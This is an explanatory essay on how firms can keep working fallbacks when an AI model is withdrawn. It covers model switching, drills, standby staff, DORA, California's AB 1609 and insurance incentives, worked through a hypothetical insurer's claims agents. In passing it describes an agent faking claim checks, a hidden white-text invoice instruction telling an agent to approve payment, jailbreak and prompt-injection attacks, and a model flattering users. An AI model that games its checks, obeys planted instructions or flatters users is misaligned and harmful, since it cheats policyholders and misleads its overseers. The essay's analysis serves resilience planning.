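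The same economists found a different pattern in a later study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The initial 50% fall is therefore a doubtful measure of how much Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT. Before the ban, beginners may have been losing time on answers they could not judge.

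ChatGPT had been out for only four months when the ban began, so few people had forgotten how to work without it and no firm had rebuilt its processes around it. In the cost formula, the share was small and the human fallback was intact. The more lasting lesson is probably that a blocked AI model, unlike a grounded aircraft, is still running somewhere, and workers who miss it may find a way to reach it, such as by appearing to connect from another country. If the authority blocked the model because of a defect, those workers would be exposed to the defect again.

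### When the replacement has the same fault

How much a switch helps depends on how often each model shows the fault that prompted it. Suppose the insurer withdraws a model because it cheats, for example by marking a claim as checked without opening the file. If that model cheated in 50 percent of test runs and a rival cheats in 1 percent, switching to the rival removes nearly all of the problem. Another candidate might cheat in 60 percent of runs, which would make the problem worse.

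The insurer would have to test each candidate model for this fault on its own claims before choosing one, because a model that behaves well on other tasks may not behave well on those claims.

Other faults are common to most models, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A fraudulent claimant might put a line in white text on an invoice telling the agent to approve the payment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million such attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attackers could get nearly every agent to break most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. An insurer that withdrew its model because of this weakness would have found it in the replacements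 available at the time.

Models also make similar ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models, which a firm would want to switch to, had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This is probably partly because developers use much of the same internet text and similar training methods.

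A shared fault changes how sure an authority must be before it acts. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a defect would do harm H of 10,000, and that switching models costs 500. If the replacement is free of the defect, the authority should order the switch once it thinks the defect more than 5 percent likely. If the replacement would do a fraction q of the same harm, switching prevents only the remaining 1 − q, and the threshold becomes:

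p > C / [(1 − q)·H]

Switching models is worthwhile if the probability of a defect is above 10 percent when q is 0.5, or above 50 percent when q is 0.9. When q is above 0.95, switching costs more than it saves even if the defect is certain. Falling back on people costs much more than switching, 7,300 in the worst of the earlier cases, but it prevents all the harm if people don't have the same fault. With q at 0.9, the authority should order a switch of models if it puts the probability of a defect between 50 and about 76 percent, and have people take over if it puts the probability higher.

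Conventional software can do some of the work when an AI model is withdrawn. A program that follows fixed rules can't act on an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it doesn't interpret the text as instructions. If such a program could settle half of the claims office's 1,800 routine claims a day, and the 20 assessors settled another 200, together they would cover 55 percent of the work, compared with 10 percent for the assessors alone. But the office would need to have kept the program and updated its rules to match the policies the insurer now sells.

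### Earlier versions and open-weight models

Going back to an earlier version of the same model is usually the fastest switch, because the contract, the connections and most of the prompts stay the same. It was also the fastest option for airlines that went back to earlier software on their A320s. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. The company began restoring the previous version three days later, which took about 24 hours.

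As with the A320, this worked because the company had traced the problem to a single update. Restoring an earlier version doesn't remove a fault that version already had, and closely related models may pass on faults that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. For such a hidden fault, a rival company's model is a safer replacement than one closely related to the withdrawn model.

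Customers usually can't keep an old version, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier decides when to retire it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring an old model back, but the promise doesn't oblige it to offer old models to customers. Writing an exit plan, as EU rules require insurers to do, is one way to find out in advance what a supplier will provide.

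Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. The supplier can't retire that copy or cut off access to it, which makes it a useful backup in a contract dispute like Anthropic's. Sankar said the models now available to the Pentagon include Nemotron, an open-weight model from the chip company Nvidia.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, but a reserve model only has to be good enough for the job. If the insurer's agents were already settling claims two years ago, an open-weight model as capable as the one they used at the time could take over.

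The insurer would still need computers powerful enough to run the model and engineers to maintain it, and it would have to do its own testing. Downloading a model as a reserve without ever connecting it to anything would spare the insurer only the first part of the switch. Open weights would also make it harder to withdraw the model if it turned out to have the dangerous fault. An authority could order companies to stop using it, but nobody could recall every copy.

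## Keeping a fallback usable, and who pays for it

If an insurer withdraws an AI model and the replacement might have the same fault, it still needs people to do the work. Its emergency plan probably says that claims assessors will take over. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), written for British financial firms, says that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". By its test, people count as a fallback for an AI system only if the firm has enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

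Shelby calls a fallback fictional if the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay. The fallback at the claims office with 20 assessors and 2,000 claims a day is close to fictional. Its plan would name real people, but they could settle only 7 percent of the claims.

The test gives only a yes or no answer, though coverage is a matter of degree. British financial regulators deal with this by requiring firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption it can bear, and to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The claims office might decide that it must settle urgent claims the day they arrive but can leave routine ones for a month, and then work out how many assessors it needs.

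### Systems with and without a fallback

Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems into four tiers, based on how much an important service depends on them and what could replace them. A system is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, with people or fixed rules doing the work. It is irreducible if nothing could take over, so the service stops when the system does.

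| Tier | Importance to the service | Fallback | Shelby's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, seek assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model, people or fixed rules | Decide how much disruption is tolerable and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure the system doesn't drift into more important work |
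| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

A system can move up a tier without any change to its software. One of Shelby's examples is a tier 2 chatbot that answers customers' first questions at a firm whose contact centre could still handle them all. The chatbot moves towards tier 1 if the firm cuts the contact centre to save money. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in tier 1 if the firm scraps the rules rather than keeping them up to date as a fallback.

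Of the measures advised for tier 1, only creating a fallback makes an emergency withdrawal less disruptive. Informing the board and getting assurances from a supplier do not provide coverage on the day of a withdrawal, and an exit plan helps only if there is time to carry it out. Shelby's examples are invented, and nobody has tested whether firms that use the framework cope better. He suggests scoring the time and effort a replacement would take instead of using the three classes.

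A firm also has to notice when it needs its fallback. Shelby points out that an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so equipment that checks only whether the system is running will show no fault. He wants firms to decide in advance how many errors they will accept before they treat the system as failed.

### Manual practice

The simplest way to keep people able to do a job is to have them do some of it. In 2013 the FAA encouraged US airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The claims office could have each assessor spend half a day a week settling routine claims without AI. Together they would settle about 20 claims a day, or 1 percent of the total, using the equivalent of two assessors' working time.

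Practice preserves skill but adds no staff, so coverage would rise from 7 percent to at most 10 percent. Practice also helps the office notice faults, because the agents can process the claims staff practice on, without acting on them, and the office can compare the results. If the agents' error rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, comparing about 420 claims over a month would reveal about 17 errors instead of 8.

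*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) also recommends occasional unaided tasks, to show whether AI is helping less experienced workers learn or hiding a loss of skill. It cites a review of workplace courses in coping with stress, whose average effect fell from 0.26 standard deviations soon after the course to 0.07 at a later follow-up. Those courses are a different kind of training, but the decline suggests that a single refresher course would not be enough. Nobody has measured how much practice a claims assessor needs to stay fast.

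Manual practice fails if it leaves out part of the job. If the agents still sort the claims and fetch the documents, the assessors practise only the final decision and could miss a step they don't know about, as the Finnish accountants did. Assessors who see the agent's answer first practise checking it rather than assessing the claim themselves. A busy manager may also cancel the sessions, since nothing goes wrong in the weeks after they are cancelled.

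### Withdrawal drills

In a withdrawal drill, the firm switches the system off for a time and measures how much work gets done, which gives it an actual figure for coverage. If the claims office switched off its agents for a day, about 1,860 claims would wait until the next morning, when the agents could clear them. That delay is the main drawback, and the office could let the agents handle urgent claims that the assessors had not reached by the afternoon.

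A smaller drill is cheaper but can overstate how much work the staff could cover. Suppose the office withholds only a tenth of the day's claims from the agents and gives all 200 to its 20 assessors. They settle 140, so the office reports coverage of 70 percent, ten times what a full withdrawal would give. To get an accurate figure, it has to reduce the staff in the same proportion. Two assessors would settle 14 of the 200 claims, or 7 percent.

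A one-day drill also can't show what happens when routine claims become urgent after months of waiting, or when staff are tired. Someone should check the finished work too, because errors like the Finnish firm's can stay hidden for months. Liu and colleagues warn that a fallback has to work when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy. They add that a team can look well coordinated in an exercise even though every difficult case goes to the same specialist. A drill could test for this by sending that specialist home.

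### Standby staff and maintained procedures

Keeping enough assessors to settle all 2,000 claims would mean employing 180 more people and would cancel most of the savings from the agents. But to settle only the 200 urgent claims each day, the office needs 20 assessors working at their old speed and about four more to sort the claims. Five extra assessors and regular practice would therefore be enough for the first weeks.

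To cover routine claims as well, the office could pay former assessors to stay on call. If all 80 who left practised for two days a month, this would cost about as much as eight full-time assessors. The office could also keep its old rule-based program, with perhaps three people updating the rules. The table shows what these measures would achieve in the first week, assuming practice restores everyone's old speed, 60 of the 80 former assessors turn up, and the program can settle half of the 1,800 routine claims.

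| Arrangement | Claims settled each day | Coverage | Yearly cost, in assessors' salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assessors out of practice | 140 | 7% | 0 |
| The same 20, with regular practice | 200 | 10% | 2 |
| Also 60 former assessors on call | 800 | 40% | 10 |
| Also a rule-based program | 1,700 | 85% | 13 |

The costs leave out any fee for agreeing to be on call. Even so, the office could do most of the work for a small part of the cost of 180 extra assessors. The reserve would shrink as people retired or moved away, so the office would have to keep recruiting. A reserve shared by several insurers would work well if one of them had to withdraw its agents, but it would be far too small if they all had to at the same time.

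These people would also need up-to-date checklists, logins, screens and permission to approve payments. Maintaining them costs little compared with salaries, and using them every week for manual practice is probably the best check that they still work. The checklists should cover every step the agents perform, including steps that no person has ever done.

### Replaceable models and limits on share

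Shelby advises firms to put a layer of software between their own systems and the AI model, so that they can switch to a different model quickly without rebuilding everything. But the firm gives up features that only one supplier offers, and it has to keep testing a second model that it rarely uses. Without those tests, the firm may wrongly believe it has a working fallback, because a model can connect perfectly and still misread the claims. Switching doesn't help if both models have the same fault.

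A firm can also limit the share of work it gives to the AI until a drill shows that the fallback can cope. Suppose people still do the rest of the work and can do a fraction x more when necessary. If the system has a share s, they can cover x·(1 − s)/s of its work, so a firm that wants coverage of at least r should keep the share at or below:

s = x / (x + r)

If people can do 20 percent more work than usual, AI's share of the work can be at most about 17 percent if they must be able to take over all of it, 29 percent if they must cover half of it, and 50 percent if they must cover a fifth. Standby staff or a rule-based program would raise these limits. Keeping to a limit costs the firm the savings it would have made by adopting AI faster. A limit fails when managers raise it after a good quarter without another drill, or when the people who passed the last drill have left.

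### What the law already requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to requiring a fallback. Shelby notes that DORA covers AI systems that support a financial service. When a firm buys digital services for a critical or important function, it must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming service to clients. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house.

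The contract must allow the firm to leave in certain cases, such as when the supplier commits a serious breach or the authorities cannot supervise the firm effectively. It must also set a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Before signing, the firm has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

These rules suit cases where a supplier is failing or in dispute with its customer. They fit an emergency withdrawal less well, because a supplier can't provide a model during a transition period if an authority has just ordered everyone to stop using it. The exit rules also don't require a firm to keep staff who can do the work by hand, so it could comply by lining up a second model. Every insurer could name the same rival supplier, which might not be able to take them all at once. The exit rules deal with outside suppliers, and an insurer that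 built and ran its own agents would have no supplier to leave, though other parts of DORA require it to plan for disruption.

From 1 January 2027, California law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a human during business hours. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law themselves.

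The law is meant to help frustrated customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) opens its summary by saying that chatbots have become common "and everybody hates them". The law also helps preserve a fallback, because the people who answer requests for a human are on the payroll and deal with customers every day. Software companies are building handovers to people into their products, and one of them, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

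But a company will employ only enough people for the customers who normally ask to speak to a person. If a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and 1,000 customers ask for a person, the company needs staff for those 1,000. If it withdrew the chatbot, those employees could cover about a tenth of the conversations. The law also doesn't stop them from relying on AI tools to answer customers, and it doesn't cover work that customers never see, such as checking a claim against a policy.

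The law also excuses a company that can't comply because of an emergency or unforeseen circumstances beyond its control, including an IT outage. A company might claim this excuse just after an authority withdrew its chatbot, so the duty could lapse when customers most needed it. No court has yet decided whether the excuse would apply in that case.

Legislators weakened the bill through amendments. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an early version set a five-minute limit on response times and required a complaints process. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that version's response times too rigid. The final rule is much cheaper to meet because companies can offer appointments and spread a busy morning's requests over the next day.

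### Advice to the companies that make AI models

A developer that withdraws a model affects customers whose fallbacks it can't see. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, advised AI developers to prepare for withdrawing a model before customers came to depend on it. They expected restricting a model to become harder as more people used it for more sensitive work, because customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators would press the developer to leave it running. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, but by then few other products depended on either.

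They recommended restrictions short of shutdown. A developer can block certain users, limit how many requests each user may send, remove a feature, stop the model from using other software or ban its use in high-stakes work. It can also keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer limits requests after criminals misuse its model, exempts the customers on this list and contacts other safety-critical customers about alternatives.

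Such exemptions can leave the danger in place. In a second scenario, attackers have found ways around a model's safeguards. The developer considers keeping the service open for listed customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It removes the model completely and helps safety-critical customers move first, either to less capable systems or to human operators. That plan works only if the customers still have operators, which the developer can't arrange on the day of the withdrawal.

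*Deployment Corrections* also recognised that a cautious developer could lose business to a less cautious one, and suggested regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to offset this. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treated the same restrictions as one part of a wider set of defences and stressed that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting. OpenAI made a correction of this general kind in 2025 when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which left customers with a working model. In European finance, DORA makes the customer responsible for planning its exit from a supplier, though suppliers of important services must also have contingency plans and test them.

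### Why a firm may decline to pay

Suppose an insurer would lose 40 million if its automation were withdrawn, but only 15 million if it had standby capacity, which costs 1 million a year. The capacity would save 25 million in a withdrawal, so it pays for itself if the chance of withdrawal is above 1 in 25, or 4 percent, a year. At 6 percent, it would save an average of 1.5 million a year, half a million more than it costs.

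The managers who approve the standby capacity may never see that benefit. If the chance of a withdrawal is 6 percent a year, there is a 73 percent chance that none happens in five years. The insurer would then have spent 5 million on capacity it never used, while competitors without it could have charged less or reported higher profits.

Other people also bear part of the loss. If policyholders with unpaid claims would bear 15 million of the 25 million loss that standby capacity would prevent, the insurer itself saves only 10 million. The capacity is then worth its cost to the insurer only if the yearly chance of withdrawal is above 10 percent. Between 4 and 10 percent, it is worth the cost to the insurer and policyholders combined, but not to the insurer alone. If the insurer expects compensation from a supplier, as airlines received from Boeing, it has even less reason to prepare.

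Being unprepared may even protect a firm from an order to withdraw its agents. Suppose a defect in the agents would cause 30 million in harm, and an authority weighs the expected harm against the cost of withdrawal. Withdrawal would cost the prepared insurer 15 million, so the authority would order it once it thought a defect more than 50 percent likely. Withdrawal would cost the unprepared one 40 million, so the authority would not order it even if it were certain of the defect.

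If this makes the yearly chance of withdrawal 6 percent for a prepared insurer and 2 percent for an unprepared one, an insurer loses money by preparing. Each year, the prepared insurer pays 1 million for standby capacity and expects to lose 0.9 million from withdrawals, for a total of 1.9 million. The unprepared insurer expects to lose only 0.8 million, but its customers remain exposed to defects that an authority would otherwise have removed.

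One firm's preparations matter less when many firms use the same model. If ten such insurers would each lose 40 million, withdrawing the model from all of them costs 400 million. If one of them prepares, the total falls only to 375 million, so the authority will probably still hesitate. A rule that made all ten keep standby capacity would cut the total to 150 million, and none of them would lose business to the others by paying for it. The rule would also have to apply to competitors abroad, or at least to those selling in the same market.

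An authority could instead fine a firm that has no fallback, even before a defect appears. That threat is more believable than a threat to withdraw the system regardless of the disruption, because a fine doesn't leave policyholders waiting for their money.

### What insurance would reward

Insurers could in principle make preparation profitable by charging less to firms that keep their people skilled. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a related problem in which a client can't tell from a polished report whether an accounting firm still has people who can catch its AI's mistakes. A firm that has them can show it by promising to pay damages for any mistake that gets through. It expects to pay less often than an unskilled firm, which couldn't afford to make the same promise.

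In Bauer's main scenario, the AI fails on 25 percent of jobs, and clients can prove 60 percent of the uncaught failures. Skilled staff catch about 84 percent of failures and unskilled staff about 17 percent. For each euro of promised damages, the skilled firm therefore expects to pay about 2.4 cents per job and the unskilled one about 12.4 cents. This 10-cent difference makes the promise informative about the skill of a firm's staff.

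Clients will believe a promise only up to the amount that the firm and its insurer can pay. More insurance raises that amount, but it doesn't necessarily help clients tell skilled firms from unskilled ones. Suppose a firm passes 90 percent of the risk to an insurer that never inspects its staff and charges skilled and unskilled firms the same. The firm can now promise ten times as much, but each promised euro costs an unskilled firm only 1 cent more than a skilled one, down from 10 cents, so the larger promise is no better evidence of skill.

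Bauer shows that the range of contract sizes over which one promise can separate the two kinds of firm is proportional to:

W + (1 + λ)·q·K

W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's markup and q is the chance that an inspection reveals how skilled the firm is. If the insurer never inspects, q is 0 and K has no effect on the expression. With W at 1.2, K at 1.8 and λ at 25 percent, the expression equals 1.2 without inspection and 3.45 with perfect inspection.

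Insurance without inspection can still shift the range towards larger contracts when the insurer charges the whole profession one price, so that skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones. Skilled firms then keep about half of what they gain from proving their skill, compared with 97 percent under perfect inspection. They are better insured but have less reason to keep their people in practice.

Left alone, the insurer in this model doesn't inspect, because inspection costs money and would end the subsidy it collects. Bauer therefore favours a standard for disclosing how insurers inspect, so that firms and clients who value inspection can pay for it. The level of inspection that is best for everyone in the scenario is still low, with an 8 percent chance of revealing a firm's skill. If clients learn too much from inspections, they no longer need the firm's promise.

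The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- Firms can offer only one fixed promise or none, and they can't renegotiate it after a mistake.
- The insurer pays a fixed proportion of any damages and can't screen firms before selling them cover.
- Inspections are unbiased, and everyone cares only about average gains and losses.
- The AI's failures on different jobs are independent of one another.

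Bauer chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them. Even when promises could separate skilled firms from unskilled ones, the model also allows an outcome in which no firm offers one. He proposes testing the theory on professional firms after insurers began excluding generative AI from some liability policies in January 2026, but has not run the test.

The model also deals with catching an AI's occasional mistakes, which is a smaller task than taking over all its work. A withdrawal could affect all of an AI's customers on the same day, and an insurer covering them all would face all their claims at once. The model's basic point probably still applies to withdrawals, though. If an insurer sells cover against the cost of a withdrawal without asking for drill results, a firm with practised staff pays the same premium as one with an outdated checklist.

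### When people are the wrong fallback

Even if people do the work less safely than the AI normally does, they can be the safer choice when the AI may be defective. Suppose the insurer's agents normally decide 2 percent of claims wrongly, people get 5 percent wrong, and the suspected defect, if real, would raise the agents' error rate to 10 percent. If the chance of a defect is p, the agents' expected error rate is 2 + 8p percent, which is higher than the people's rate when p is above 37.5 percent. This calculation leaves out the claims that people are too slow to reach.

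Practice also carries a small risk. If people settle 20 claims a day by hand at those error rates, customers will get about 150 more wrong decisions a year than if the agents had settled those claims. Having the agents check each decision before the insurer sends it would catch some of these mistakes. Where mistakes are more dangerous, staff can practise on past cases or in a simulator. If handing the work to people would do more harm than the suspected defect, the firm should fall back on an older version or another model instead.

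A second complaint, that maintaining rarely used skills is wasteful, is sometimes right. In the standby example, paying 1 million a year makes no sense if the chance of withdrawal is 1 percent. Above 4 percent, the skill is worth its cost even if it goes unused, like any other option a firm pays to keep open.

Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that such skill would matter even if an AI did every task flawlessly. People would still have to decide what the AI was for and whether to keep using it, and the right to refuse it means little if they can do nothing after refusing. An organisation may want to withdraw a model that works well, as the Pentagon did. Yao also warns that the loss builds up, because each task people hand over removes a chance to practise the judgement they would need to take it back. The argument is philosophical and gives no measure of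 how much skill is enough.

Yao accepts that many skills can be left to a few specialists, and gives the example of navigating by the stars, which most people no longer need to do. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching it again, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The navy needs some officers on each ship who can do it, and training them is much cheaper than teaching every sailor. The same reasoning applies to the claims office's five extra assessors.

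Some automated work is too much for any realistic number of people to take over. If a payment network used AI to check 500 million card payments a day for fraud, checking them by hand at one minute each would take about a million people. The network could keep an older set of fixed rules for most payments and have people check only the 50,000 that looked riskiest, which would take about 100 people. It could also lower spending limits for a few weeks, accepting more fraud and more wrongly refused payments.

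That reduced service is a fallback in Shelby's sense if the network has tried it. If even reduced service is impossible, the system belongs in his first tier. Its owner should test it especially thoroughly before giving it the work, because an authority will find it hard to justify switching it off later.
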